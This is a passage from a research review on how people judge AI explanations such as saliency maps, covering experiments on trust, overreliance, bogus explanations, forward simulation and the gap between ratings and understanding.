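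Participants' behaviour did not match the trust they reported. With the best classifier, they gave up a correct answer for the classifier's wrong one in 36 per cent of possible cases with faithful highlighting, 17 per cent with random highlighting, and 6 per cent with none. The group with no highlighting, which reported the most trust, was therefore misled least often. Lai and Tan found the same order for agreement in the hotel-review experiment.

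These percentages are uncertain because the best classifier made only about one error in 15 tweets, so each participant had at most one chance to follow an error. With roughly 32 people per group, 36 and 17 per cent would be about eleven people and five. For the middle classifier, the figures were nearly identical, at 12, 13 and 11 per cent. But people who saw random highlighting more often corrected their own wrong answers against that classifier's advice, in 19 per cent of possible cases compared with 9 per cent with faithful highlighting and 5 per cent with none. This is consistent with the lower trust they reported.

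Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, tested made-up reasons for an AI's verdicts. Eighty people read the lyrics of ten old Eurovision songs, listened to short excerpts, and decided whether each song had come first or last. They then saw the AI's verdicts, which the researchers had arranged to be right half the time, and could change their answers. Half of them also read a reason for each verdict. The researchers picked a random line of the lyrics, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked for an explanation.

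Seven of the 40 people who read bogus reasons switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who read none. This difference could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.6). On average, people in both groups switched in only 8 per cent of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The group given reasons had also been right more often before seeing the AI's answer (70 per cent of the time, compared with 63), so its members may have needed advice less.

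The participants also did not seem to notice that the reasons were bogus. Of the 23 who commented on them, 16 found them plausible in at least some respect. No one pointed out that some reasons praised the singer's delivery, although the researchers had told participants that the AI had learned from artist names, countries and lyrics. Median stated trust was slightly higher with bogus reasons (−0.22) than without (−0.55) on a scale from −2 to 2, but only 31 people completed that questionnaire. This study therefore adds little to the evidence that poor explanations lower trust.

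### Where the designs differ

The table compares these four studies with four from earlier sections in which faulty explanations did little harm to trust or even increased it. The clinicians are those who received heat maps from deliberately biased X-ray models.

| Study | Result with poor explanations | Good and bad explanations side by side? | What people did | Could they check the answer? | How researchers measured trust |
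|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, huskies | Trust fell | No, no maps and then maps | Judged the model | Fairly easily | Stated |
| Nourani and colleagues | Expected accuracy fell | No, separate groups | Judged the model | Easily | Estimates of accuracy |
| Papenmeier and colleagues | Stated trust fell for two of three classifiers, behaviour was mixed | No, separate groups | Did a task, then rated the system | Fairly easily | Both |
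| Spillner and colleagues, Eurovision | No clear change | No, separate groups | Did a task, then rated the system | With difficulty | Both |
| Chu and colleagues | No significant change | No, separate groups | Did a task | With difficulty | Behaviour |
| Lai and Tan | Agreement rose, but less than with real highlighting | No, separate groups | Did a task | Hardly at all | Behaviour |
| Sadeghi and colleagues | Stated trust and switching rose | No, separate groups | Did a task, then rated the system | With difficulty | Both |
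| Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians | Maps made little difference | No, but each clinician saw both kinds in turn | Did a task | With difficulty | Behaviour, through diagnoses |

Participants in the pet experiment saw only one kind of box, and those with weak boxes still rated them as much less meaningful. So seeing a better explanation may well help people reject a bad one, but it cannot account for the split. The effect of comparison is also hard to test properly. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated maps one at a time and later compared them side by side. But they rated trust in the first part and chose the most comprehensible map in the second, so a difference between the parts could come from the question as well as from the format.

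The task participants were given matches the results better. Trust, or expected accuracy, fell most clearly when participants judged the model. The data scientists who saw rearranged charts fit this pattern, since they became less confident in the model. This may be because judging a model requires people to think beyond a single prediction. The students in the husky study considered how the classifier would work in the real world, and the students in the pet study predicted its answers for new photographs. Someone guessing an age only has to decide whether to follow the prediction in front of them. Some of the results that seem to conflict may therefore be compatible.

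But the answers in the husky and pet studies were also easier to check, and none of these eight experiments varied one of these features while holding the other fixed. Sadeghi and colleagues attribute the husky result to ease of checking. The closest test within a single study, by Maehigashi and colleagues, gives that idea mixed support. The quality of heat maps affected trust when the task was judging drowsiness, the harder of the two. This fits the view that explanations matter more when answers are hard to check, but makes it less likely that the age maps had little effect because ages are hard to judge.

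Three of these studies measured both ratings and behaviour in the same experiment. With the best tweet classifier, the group without highlighting reported the most trust but followed wrong answers least. In the Eurovision study, ratings and switching also went in opposite directions, though neither difference was reliable. In the experiment by Sadeghi and colleagues, both measures rose. The choice of measure can therefore change the result, but not in a predictable direction.

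How much attention people gave the explanations could also matter. Participants in the pet study had to rate every explanation, while people in the age study spent only about six seconds on each face. In Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 283 people predicted whether students would drop out of university. One explanation contained a hidden instruction, which 87 per cent of the participants who received it failed to follow. It appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. Across the study, people spent only about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them. People may therefore look at an explanation closely enough to find it poor only when the AI's answer surprises them or a researcher asks about the explanation. None of the experiments in the table tested this by asking only some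 participants to rate each explanation.

### A bad model or an uninformative map

The maps in the husky study correctly showed what a bad model relied on, so the students who lost trust in the classifier only had to notice the snow and believe the maps. A person who takes every map at face value would have done very well in that study, but she might also reject a sound model because a random map highlighted the wall behind someone's face. The study shows that people can learn from a faithful map of a bad model, but not that they can recognise a map that contains no information about the model.

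*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) describes an experiment with photographs of wolves and huskies. People on Mechanical Turk studied five of a biased classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new photographs. During the training, some saw real explanations, some saw none, and a control group saw maps of whatever stood out visually in the photograph, which a program can produce without using the classifier. These maps made people worse at predicting the classifier's answers than no explanation did.

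Participants who recognised the maps as uninformative could have ignored them, and should have done about as well as people without maps. At least some participants must have believed the maps or been distracted by them. The experiment measured prediction, not trust. Its control maps may also have been more convincing than a random blotch, because the animal is often the most noticeable part of a photograph.

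The random words in the tweet experiment are the best evidence that people respond to an uninformative explanation with distrust, but it is unclear whether participants recognised that the words were uninformative. A participant who realised that they were random might have trusted the whole system less, reasonably suspecting that a product with one broken feature may have others. But participants would also have given the classifier a low rating if they believed it had relied on those words.

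## Why people accept a map that misses the object

High and low ratings can each reflect different beliefs about an explanation. Someone who calls a map reasonable when it highlights a wall instead of the object may have barely looked at it, or may have looked closely and thought of a reason for the highlighting. There are at least six possible reasons people accept such maps. They lead to different predictions, though several could apply to the same person and nobody seems to have tested all six against each other.

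### The answer looks right

Someone who thinks a man looks about 40 may accept the map because the model also guessed 40. One participant in the experiment by Chu and colleagues followed the model despite its poor maps because the ages sounded mostly correct, and people checking dog-breed models relied mainly on the labels. If people accept maps for this reason, they should rate the same map higher when the answer beside it looks right than when it looks wrong.

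*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), a study of a classifier for handwritten digits, offers some support for the idea that people judge the answer first and then carry that judgement over to the explanation. As the classifier's error rate rose, people gave lower ratings for correctness, reasonableness and trust. They trusted classifiers with error rates of 30 to 60 per cent significantly less than one with a rate of 3 per cent. But the explanations also affected how people judged the answers, since they rated wrong answers as slightly more correct when the classifier showed examples to explain them (1.82, compared with 1.62 without).

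*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) provides weaker support. People practised a task with an AI agent before a test, and those who made more errors in the test were less satisfied with the practice (a correlation of −0.39) but hardly less satisfied with the agent (−0.07). This support is weaker because the errors were the participants' own, and good practice could have both raised satisfaction and reduced errors.

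One result counts against this account. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked 32 trained undergraduates to rate how well explanations revealed the reasons for a model's behaviour. The ratings did not differ significantly between cases where the model was right and those where it was wrong. However, the explanations concerned film reviews and census records, and the students had passed a test on the explanation method. People who answer a vaguer question, such as whether an explanation "seems reasonable", may find it harder to judge the explanation separately from the model's answer. This account would fail if untrained viewers also gave saliency maps the same ratings whether the model's answer looked right or wrong.

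### Checking the map is not worth the effort

People may also skip the map because studying it takes more effort than it is worth. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. On this view, people who accept wrong answers are making a choice that depends on the effort and reward involved.

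Five studies tested the idea with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50).

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route clearly reduced the acceptance of wrong answers only in hard mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations help when they save people a lot of work. In the statistical model's units, the reduction was 1.74 for hard mazes (95 per cent interval 0.89 to 2.76), 0.92 for medium ones (−0.31 to 2.08) and 0.16 for easy ones (−1.68 to 2.17). The interval for easy mazes includes 1.74, so the route might have helped just as much there. From these figures, the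 difference between hard and easy mazes could be roughly anywhere from −0.6 to 3.7. The study therefore shows that the explanation helped in hard mazes, but gives only weak evidence that difficulty was the reason.

The other studies make a better case that effort matters:

- When the AI gave its route as a written list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong answers than with the highlighted route, and about as many as with no explanation.
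- When the part of the route beyond the wall appeared in blue, the 15 people who saw it accepted none of the wrong answers.
- People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent.
- Asked to choose between better pay and easier work, people gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted route than for a written one. This was worth just under 2 cents.

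People can check a route through a maze by following it to the exit, but they can't prove someone's age by studying a saliency map. Vasconcelos and colleagues list highlighted image patches among the explanations that their theory might not extend to, so applying it to saliency maps is conjecture.

The theory also needs adjusting to fit the random maps. Seeing that a red blotch is on the wall takes almost no effort, so the effort of checking cannot explain why people would miss it. But people may notice the blotch and ignore it, even when the best guessers get double pay, because thinking about it would not improve their guess. A better test would pay people for identifying maps that did not come from the model. If they still accepted random maps when offered a large bonus and plenty of time, lack of effort would not be the reason.

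### The machine may see something the viewer does not

A viewer may assume that the model had a reason for marking the wall and think of one herself, such as that the lighting reveals something about age that people overlook. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, observed something similar with three simulated robots that had to cross a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food.

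All three robots used the same algorithm and made identical moves. One gave reasons in ordinary language, one only announced each move, and one displayed unlabelled numbers. The numbers were the algorithm's estimates of how useful each possible move would be. They determined the robot's choice but did not show why one move had a higher estimate than another. The participants were 96 students on a university AI course and 83 people from Mechanical Turk with no knowledge of AI or programming. They ranked the robots on five qualities and explained their rankings in writing.

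The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, but ranked the robot that displayed numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves. Many thought the numbers would help them diagnose a failure, although they could not say what the numbers meant. A few worked out that the robot chose the move with the highest number.

Ehsan and colleagues call this unwarranted faith in numbers, which is a little harsh. The numbers came from the algorithm and governed the robot's moves, so the students were right to suspect a method behind them. Their mistake was to credit one robot with more intelligence when all three worked in the same way. A viewer who suspects a method behind a random map makes a bigger mistake, because there is no method, but she has no easy way of knowing that.

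If people accept odd maps because they think of their own reasons for them, they should do so most readily when they have little idea how to do the task themselves, as may have happened with the random highlighting in hotel reviews. If people who could think of no reason for a red spot accepted it as readily as people who could, that would count against this explanation. There is already some reason to doubt it for faces, because the participants whom Chu and colleagues quote on the odd locations treat them as faults, and none suggests what the model might have seen there. It is therefore still conjecture that people supply such reasons for saliency maps.

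### A heat map looks scientific

The look of a heat map might also impress a viewer who has no idea why the wall would matter. The copying-machine experiment raised the possibility that the mere form of a reason can persuade people, at least to grant small favours, and a coloured overlay has the form of a technical result.

The comments collected by Ehsan and colleagues show that this can happen with numbers. One student wrote of "an aura of intelligence", and a participant without AI training judged the robot intelligent because its output was impossible to understand. Technical training did not protect people, as the odds of ranking the robot with the numbers higher were about twice as high among the students as among the others. The groups were similar in age and education, but they may have differed in more than their knowledge of AI.

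However, the same robot came last in the combined rankings because people found it unfriendly and hard to follow. Looking technical evidently made it seem clever without making people prefer it. Heat maps also did badly in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which tested explanations of software agents that learn by trial and error. On average, people rated heat maps 2.63 for satisfaction and 3.0 for how understandable they were, compared with 3.71 and 4.38 for the type of explanation the paper proposes. The proposed explanations had the highest average on every quality except trust, so a technical look may still help with trust.

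Neither study compared a scientific-looking map with a plainer version of the same map. A researcher could do this by showing some people a heat map and others the same regions circled in pencil. If both groups accepted the regions equally often, the scientific look would not explain why people accept them. Until someone runs this test, the idea that heat maps persuade people by looking scientific is a guess based on how people react to numbers.

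### Colour, blur and spread

The colours in a saliency map depend on how the method's numbers are scaled. Chu and colleagues scaled the colours separately for each image, so that roughly the top 2 per cent of pixels would have the strongest colour, however small their values were. Viewers therefore could not tell from the colour whether those pixels had influenced the prediction strongly or hardly at all.

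Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested whether the way a map is drawn affects how well it seems to fit an object. Each of their 90 participants judged 60 maps of photographed objects. A third saw coloured heat maps, a third saw contour lines, and a third saw plain masks that showed only the regions above some threshold. For each map, participants saw nine displays with different settings and selected all those, if any, that they thought faithfully captured the object.

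A common automatic score for fit is the overlap between the marked area *S* and the object *G*, divided by the total area that the two cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S \cup G|}$$

Suppose an object covers 100 squares. A large map marks 400 squares, including 80 of the object's. Its score is the number of shared squares divided by the number covered by the map, the object or both, which is 80/420, or 0.19. A small map marks 25 squares, 20 of them on the object, so its score is 20/105, also 0.19. The two maps get the same score, although the first marks mostly background and the second misses most of the object.

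People accepted maps that spilled far over the object more often than maps that covered too little of it, selecting on average 3.59 and 2.41 of the nine displays respectively. They were more tolerant of spilling with heat maps (3.90) and contours (4.24) than with masks (2.63). Zhao and colleagues suggest that people used the colours to discount the weaker regions, which a mask does not allow. People also accepted maps with concentrated colour more often than maps with complicated, scattered colour, especially when the map spilled over the object.

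People who preferred large maps may have tolerated less error than it seems. The researchers classified each map as too large or too small at one fixed threshold, but the nine displays used other settings. Some of these hid the weaker values, which shrank the visible area of a large map and made it fit the object better. With masks and contours, people tended to choose higher thresholds for the large maps, so some of the displays they accepted may have followed the object fairly closely.

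This account fits the spurious-model maps in the age experiment, many of which spilled over the face in this way. It fits the random maps less well, because they avoided the face. Zhao and colleagues left out large and small maps that had almost no overlap with the object because they expected that how these maps were drawn would make no difference. If new colours and more blur did not change the ratings of a random map, the way it was drawn could not explain why people accept it.

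Zhao and colleagues' pilot work is also relevant to the age experiment, in which participants saw only one map at a time. When people in the pilot saw one display at a time, their judgements varied widely and depended strongly on the order of the maps, so the researchers switched to grids of nine. However, Zhao and colleagues asked whether a map fitted an object, while the age experiment asked whether it was a sensible reason for an answer.

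### Habits of answering surveys

Some people tend to agree with any suggestion in a questionnaire, and some give favorable answers to be polite to the researchers who pay them. Chu and colleagues asked whether the explanations seemed reasonable, which invites agreement, and did not report a version that asked whether they seemed unreasonable. These habits could have raised the ratings of all the maps, but the experiment did not measure them, so this is conjecture.

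It is possible to work out how common the habit would have to be. Suppose that a share *p* of the participants automatically answered 6 out of 7. The average among the others who saw random maps would then be

$$\frac{4.71 - 6p}{1 - p}$$

Participants who didn't answer automatically would have found the random maps slightly unreasonable on average, rating them below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only if *p*, the share who did answer automatically, is more than about 0.36. If half answered automatically, the average among the others would be 3.4 for random maps and 4.7 for strong ones, a difference twice as large as the published one.

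Inattentive participants who ticked options at random would average about 4, so they would have lowered the rating of 4.71. Inattention to the maps could still help explain why participants stayed close to the model's predictions, which politeness in the final questionnaire cannot explain.

Survey habits also don't explain some of the other findings. Ehsan and colleagues had participants rank the robots from first to last, so a habit of agreeing could not raise every robot's rank, and the students still ranked the robot that gave numbers above the one that made announcements for intelligence. A simple test for this habit would be to ask half the participants whether the maps seemed unreasonable. If they agreed as readily as the others agreed that the maps seemed reasonable, habit would be a likely cause of the acceptance. If they disagreed, most of the acceptance would be genuine.

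### One portrait, six readings

Suppose a model correctly estimates that a man is 40, and the saliency map shows one red spot on the wall behind him. A viewer rates the map 5 out of 7 for reasonableness. She does not know whether the spot is random, comes from another model, or correctly shows what this model relied on.

| Reason | How she arrives at 5 | Is she making a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| The answer looks right | The man looks about 40 to her, so she assumes that the map is fine too. | Yes, because a model can give a correct answer for a bad reason. |
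| Checking is not worth it | She notices the spot, cannot use it to improve her guess, and moves on. | Not in a small online task, but she would be if she had to approve the model for use. |
| The machine may see something | She supposes that the wall belongs to an office, which would suggest a man of working age. | Not if she treats this as a guess. |
| It looks scientific | The colours remind her of a medical scan. | Yes, because software can colour any set of numbers this way. |
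| Colour, blur and spread | The faint edge of the spot touches the man's ear, so she thinks the map includes his face. | Yes, but the drawing is partly to blame. |
| Survey habits | She picks 5 to be agreeable. | No, but a researcher who takes the 5 as her opinion is. |

The third reading, that the model found a clue in the background, is harder to defend after several portraits if the red spot falls on an office wall, then on a patch of sky and then on somebody's sleeve. Participants in the age experiment might have noticed this, but only if they remembered where the earlier spots were.

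## How people rate explanations and what they learn from them

A rating of 5 out of 7 does not show whether the viewer learned anything about the model. In the chess experiment, satisfaction ratings apparently did not reflect a difference between placebos and useful advice that was visible in the players' moves. To find out what people have learned, researchers therefore need to test them as well as give them a questionnaire.

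### Predicting what the model will answer

The usual test is forward simulation, in which people use explanations to predict a model's output. It typically has four steps:

1. Participants study some inputs together with the model's answers and, in most groups, explanations of those answers.
2. They see new inputs without the model's answers and predict what it will answer.
3. The researchers count how many predictions match the model's output. The truth is irrelevant here, so someone who correctly predicts a mistake gets the point.
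4. The researchers compare the score with chance, or with the scores of people who saw other explanations or none.

Suppose the maps in the first step show that a train detector relies on rails. Someone who understands this will predict that the model misses a train when long grass hides the rails and reports a train on an empty track. A person who has learned only that the model is good at finding trains will wrongly expect it to be right in both cases.

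Prior knowledge can spoil the test. If a model is nearly always right, anyone who can recognise a train can predict the model's answers without understanding how it works. Researchers avoid this by including many of the model's mistakes or by choosing a task that nobody knows how to do. A map that stays visible in the second step can also reveal the answer. If the maps for "wolf" were always larger than those for "husky", participants could predict every answer correctly without knowing what the model relied on.

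### Maps that are partly right

Earlier experiments mostly compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones, in tasks where people could fall back on their own knowledge. To vary correctness by degrees, Baer and colleagues needed to know the exact reason for every answer, so they used artificial time series (curves of values over time).

Each curve had 200 points and rose and fell at random. Over a stretch of 30 points, the researchers added either a peak, which made the curve class A, or a valley, which made it class B. The random part had bumps of similar size, so the added peak or valley did not stand out. A simulated AI, rather than a trained model, gave the right class every time, and by design the added peak or valley was the reason for its answer.

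A heat map coloured that stretch, with noise added to make it look like the output of a real method. The map showed where to look but not whether the curve had a peak or a valley there, so it could stay on the screen during the test without giving the answer away. To make the map less correct, the researchers slid the coloured stretch to the left or right, and the displaced maps looked just like the correct ones. The coloured stretch was off by four or five points when it overlapped the true stretch by 85 per cent, and by 13 or 14 points when it overlapped by 55 per cent.

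The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each saw maps with one level of overlap. They predicted which class the AI would assign to 20 practice curves, learning its answer after each, and then to 20 test curves without feedback. Chance accuracy was 0.50. Finally, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap with the true stretch | Participants | Average accuracy in the test | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
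|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

Accuracy was 0.146 lower at 70 per cent overlap than with fully correct maps, and 0.165 lower at 55 per cent. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The result for 85 per cent is inconclusive. Accuracy was 0.066 lower, but the interval runs from a loss of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017. Baer and colleagues had decided beforehand that a loss of 0.10, or two more errors in 20, would matter, and they could not rule out a loss that large.

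They could rule it out for the step from 70 to 55 per cent, and they suggest that correctness matters only down to some threshold. The evidence for a threshold is weak, because people at 70 per cent were already close to guessing. A further loss of 0.10 would have taken them to 0.444, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A steady decline that stops at chance would produce the same figures.

With fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many others stayed near chance. The averages don't show this split. At 70 and 55 per cent overlap, nobody got more than 15. A person who guesses has about a 2 per cent chance of getting 15 or more, so even the best scores among the 98 people in these two groups could be luck. The less correct maps reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than slightly reducing everyone's understanding.

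A map covering more than half of the right stretch was little use. Participants had to discover the rule from examples, and a displaced map includes part of a neighbouring bump that has nothing to do with the answer. Baer and colleagues cannot tell whether these maps contained too little usable information or drew attention to the wrong place, because every group had a map. Some people also had trouble with the format. When asked about the pattern, twenty-three participants, including six with fully correct maps, described only the colouring, not the curve.

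### Feeling that one understands

After the test, participants rated five statements about the explanations. With fully correct maps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40 per cent at 70 per cent overlap and 37 per cent at 55 per cent. People were therefore somewhat sensitive to the quality of the maps. If the two groups with lower overlap are combined, a difference this large from the fully correct group would occur by chance in about 2 of 100 experiments (calculated from the published percentages). The ratings in the age-guessing experiment also fell as the maps got worse.

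More participants claimed to understand the AI than could predict its answers well or name the pattern it used. In the two groups with the least correct saliency maps, about 38 of 98 participants said they understood the AI, though they could hardly predict its answers, and only six could name the pattern. With fully correct maps, about 30 of 51 said they understood it, 23 predicted its answers well and 14 named the pattern.

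Naming the pattern is a strict test, because an abstract curve is hard to describe in a few words. Of the 23 people who predicted well, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some of them may have learned to use the maps without being able to say what they had learned.

Correlating the ratings with accuracy shows whether people who felt they understood were more accurate. Averaged over the four groups, none of the five ratings correlated with accuracy above 0.24. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 in the group with fully correct maps, and most were close to zero in the other groups. Baer and colleagues conclude that ratings may be least informative where they would matter most.

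In the two groups with the least correct maps, test scores varied little beyond what guessing would produce, so there was little for the ratings to predict. Guessing alone would give scores on a 20-question test a standard deviation of 0.112, and the observed values were 0.131 and 0.125, so luck accounted for about three-quarters of the variance. The group with 85 per cent overlap is better evidence because its scores varied much more than guessing would explain, and most of the correlations between its ratings and scores were also near zero. With only 51 people, however, a true correlation of 0.25 could easily be missed.

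Average ratings were higher for fully correct maps than for the least correct ones, as were accuracy scores. But an individual participant's claim to understand the AI was a poor guide to whether that person could predict it.

### Real maps against a map of nothing in particular

Real saliency maps of photographs can teach people something, depending on the task. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* reports three forward-simulation experiments, including the one with wolves and huskies. Each experiment had eight groups of about 30 people. One group studied the model's answers without maps, six each saw maps from a different real method, and a control group saw uninformative maps that highlighted whatever stood out visually in the photograph. Nobody saw maps during the tests.

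The paper divides each group's accuracy by that of the people who had no maps:

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\Pr(\text{prediction matches the model, after practice with maps})}{\Pr(\text{prediction matches the model, after practice without maps})}$$

In the last of three tests on wolves and huskies, for example, people who had practised with GradCAM maps predicted 84.1 per cent of the answers and people without maps predicted 62.9 per cent, a ratio of 1.34. The table combines the three tests in each experiment.

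| | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 242 | 240 | 241 |
| What made the model hard to predict | It relied on the background | The two plant families look alike to non-experts | It often confused kit foxes with red foxes |
| Utility of the uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Utility of the six real methods | 1.06 to 1.34 | 1.05 to 1.13 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
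| Significantly better than no map | GradCAM, occlusion, SmoothGrad | Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | None |

(Occlusion covers parts of the image in turn and records how much the score falls.)

All six real methods beat the uninformative map for wolves and huskies and for leaves, but only three did for foxes. The significance tests compare each method with no map, not with the uninformative map. This hardly matters for wolves and huskies, because people who had practised with GradCAM scored about 24 percentage points higher than the control group at predicting the answers. For leaves, the lead over the control group was only about 8 points with the best methods, though it is probably real.

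The paper's conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none is less certain. In the experiment with wolves and huskies, the control group averaged 3 points lower than people without maps, a gap that chance could easily produce with 30 people per group. For leaves, the control group did slightly better than people without maps.

These experiments did not measure whether people found the maps reasonable. The control group might have rated its maps as highly as the other groups did, while learning less from them.

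The results for foxes suggest a limit to what even a good map can teach. Maps show where the important part of an image is, but not what matters about it. If a map marks a fox's ears, the viewer still has to guess whether the model relied on their shape, size or colour, and the ears of the two species look much alike. With the three experiments combined, maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two categories looked more alike. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that draws on this work, concludes that saliency maps are good enough to reveal a bias in simple cases but fail in complex ones. One possible reason it gives is that maps don't show what matters about the marked region. The other is that models may need to reason more as people do before people can follow them.

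Faithfulness, as measured by blotting out the highest-ranked pixels, did not predict which methods helped people, and there was a hint that more faithful methods helped less. This seems to contradict Baer and colleagues' experiment with curves, in which more correct maps clearly helped. But they point out that real methods also differ in how their maps look and how complicated they are. The maps in the curve experiment differed only in position, so it gives better evidence about correctness, although its task was much more artificial.

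### Three yardsticks for the same maps

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings, abilities and mathematical metrics. The 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology, and each saw maps from one of three methods. For each of 12 kinds of object, they looked at three photographs with maps, estimated what percentage of such photographs the classifier gets right, and predicted whether it would be right on each of six more.

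| | GradCAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanations, out of 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the classifier, out of 5 | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Error in estimating its accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Mathematical metrics on which the method came first | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

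GradCAM was significantly better than LIME and Guided Backpropagation at helping people estimate accuracy, and better than LIME at helping them make predictions about single photographs. Guided Backpropagation did best on the metrics, which covered faithfulness, robustness, complexity and overlap with the object. People's ratings of the three methods did not differ significantly.

Kares and colleagues take this to mean that the three kinds of evaluation disagree, but the ratings may be better described as insensitive. Average satisfaction ranks the methods in the same order as the abilities do. The interval for satisfaction with LIME runs from 0.33 points below GradCAM to 0.11 above, so people may well have been less satisfied with LIME, which taught them less. Trust in the classifier does not follow that order, but there is no obvious reason it should, since everyone was judging the same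 classifier.

Part of GradCAM's lead may also come from how the researchers displayed its maps. They laid them over a clearly visible photograph, while the LIME maps had only a faint one behind them and the Guided Backpropagation maps had none. For those two methods, viewers had to match the marks to the original picture above.

The metrics conflicted more seriously with people's abilities, and their results are also questionable in themselves. Kares and colleagues cautiously suggest using Guided Backpropagation where faithfulness matters most, but its maps hardly changed when Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues scrambled the network. Even if that test has flaws, Guided Backpropagation's high scores on the metrics are not reliable evidence that its maps show what a network has learned.

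After reading the instructions and doing two examples, 96 per cent of participants agreed that they had a good understanding of how to evaluate a classifier with saliency maps. But they then misjudged the classifier's accuracy by about 20 points and got more than a third of their predictions wrong. Kares and colleagues call this only slightly better than chance, meaning 50 per cent. If the classifier was usually right, someone who always predicted a correct answer might have made fewer errors.

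### A map that contains the answer

People might learn so little from saliency maps because the methods that produce them are poor. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* with an "oracle" map, an artificial map designed to reveal the right answer. Participants, who all had some experience with machine learning, compared two models for detecting buses and trains. One model was sound, but the researchers had trained the other on wrongly labelled photographs, so it detected cars, vans and trucks instead.

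If a model detected a bus or train, its oracle map marked a vehicle, or a rectangular area if the photograph contained no vehicle. If the model detected nothing, the map marked some other object. When the models agreed, the more confident model's map was brighter. A third picture showed the difference between the two maps, which always indicated which model was better for that photograph.

Participants studied 32 examples and then answered 15 questions. In twelve, they chose which model was more likely to be right about a given photograph, and in three, they chose which one a company should use. People without maps got 67.8 per cent right. Those who saw the oracle map only with the examples got 72.2 per cent, and those who also had it during the test got 75.6 per cent. Neither improvement was significant (p = 0.52 and 0.25).

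The study was too small to show that an ideal map is useless. Its 43 participants were split into seven groups of about six. The published intervals match a calculation that treats all of a group's answers as independent, which makes them too narrow. Even with these narrow intervals, the data are consistent with an improvement of about 20 points from having the oracle map throughout.

The average score of 75.6 per cent is more revealing than the lack of statistical significance. Anyone who had worked out the rule would have answered all 12 questions about photographs correctly and scored at least 80 per cent, even with the other three wrong. Participants also interpreted the map in widely different ways. One thought that a model was detecting long horizontal smears.

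The oracle maps may have helped people describe the models, but the groups were too small to be sure. Five of the 12 people who saw oracle maps mentioned the bad model's main flaw, its mistakes with cars, compared with one of the six who saw no maps and three of the 24 who saw real maps from SmoothGrad or GradCAM.

A second task gives stronger evidence that maps can hinder people. Participants had to predict whether blurring part of a photograph would change a model's answer. When the model had found no bus or train in the original, blurring usually made no difference. Five of the six people without maps noticed this, but only three of the 24 with real maps did. Fisher's exact test, calculated from the published percentages, gives a p-value of about 0.002 for this difference. One person who had studied GradCAM maps thought instead that the model had trouble with vehicles at an angle of more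 than 45 degrees. However, people with real maps predicted no worse than people without, so missing the pattern did not visibly hurt their predictions.

### What raters reward

If ratings do not closely follow what people learn, they may partly follow how plausible an explanation looks. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, asked 200 people on Mechanical Turk to rate GradCAM maps of cats and dogs from 1 to 10. Ten other people had marked the parts of each photograph that they thought best represented the animal. The ratings correlated at 0.43 with how well the maps matched these marks, but at only 0.27 with how well they matched the animal's full outline. Raters evidently preferred maps that marked the parts people find telling, such as the face.

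No rater gave any map less than 3, although some maps matched the animals poorly, for example by marking only one of several. If people seldom use the bottom of a scale, its midpoint is not neutral. The average of 4.71 out of 7 for random maps in the age experiment may therefore reflect less approval than it seems to. But the two sets of ratings used different scales and questions, and the cat and dog maps were not random.

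Mohseni and colleagues also report that raters minded less when a map coloured the background than when it missed part of the animal. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that people tolerate maps that spill beyond an object. The size of this bias is uncertain because the two kinds of error had different ranges. From the lowest rating to the highest, the fitted lines fall from 0.265 to 0.144 for background errors and from 0.525 to 0.219 for missed parts (calculated from the published slopes). These are drops of 46 and 58 per cent, so raters may have treated the two kinds of error more alike than the slopes suggest.

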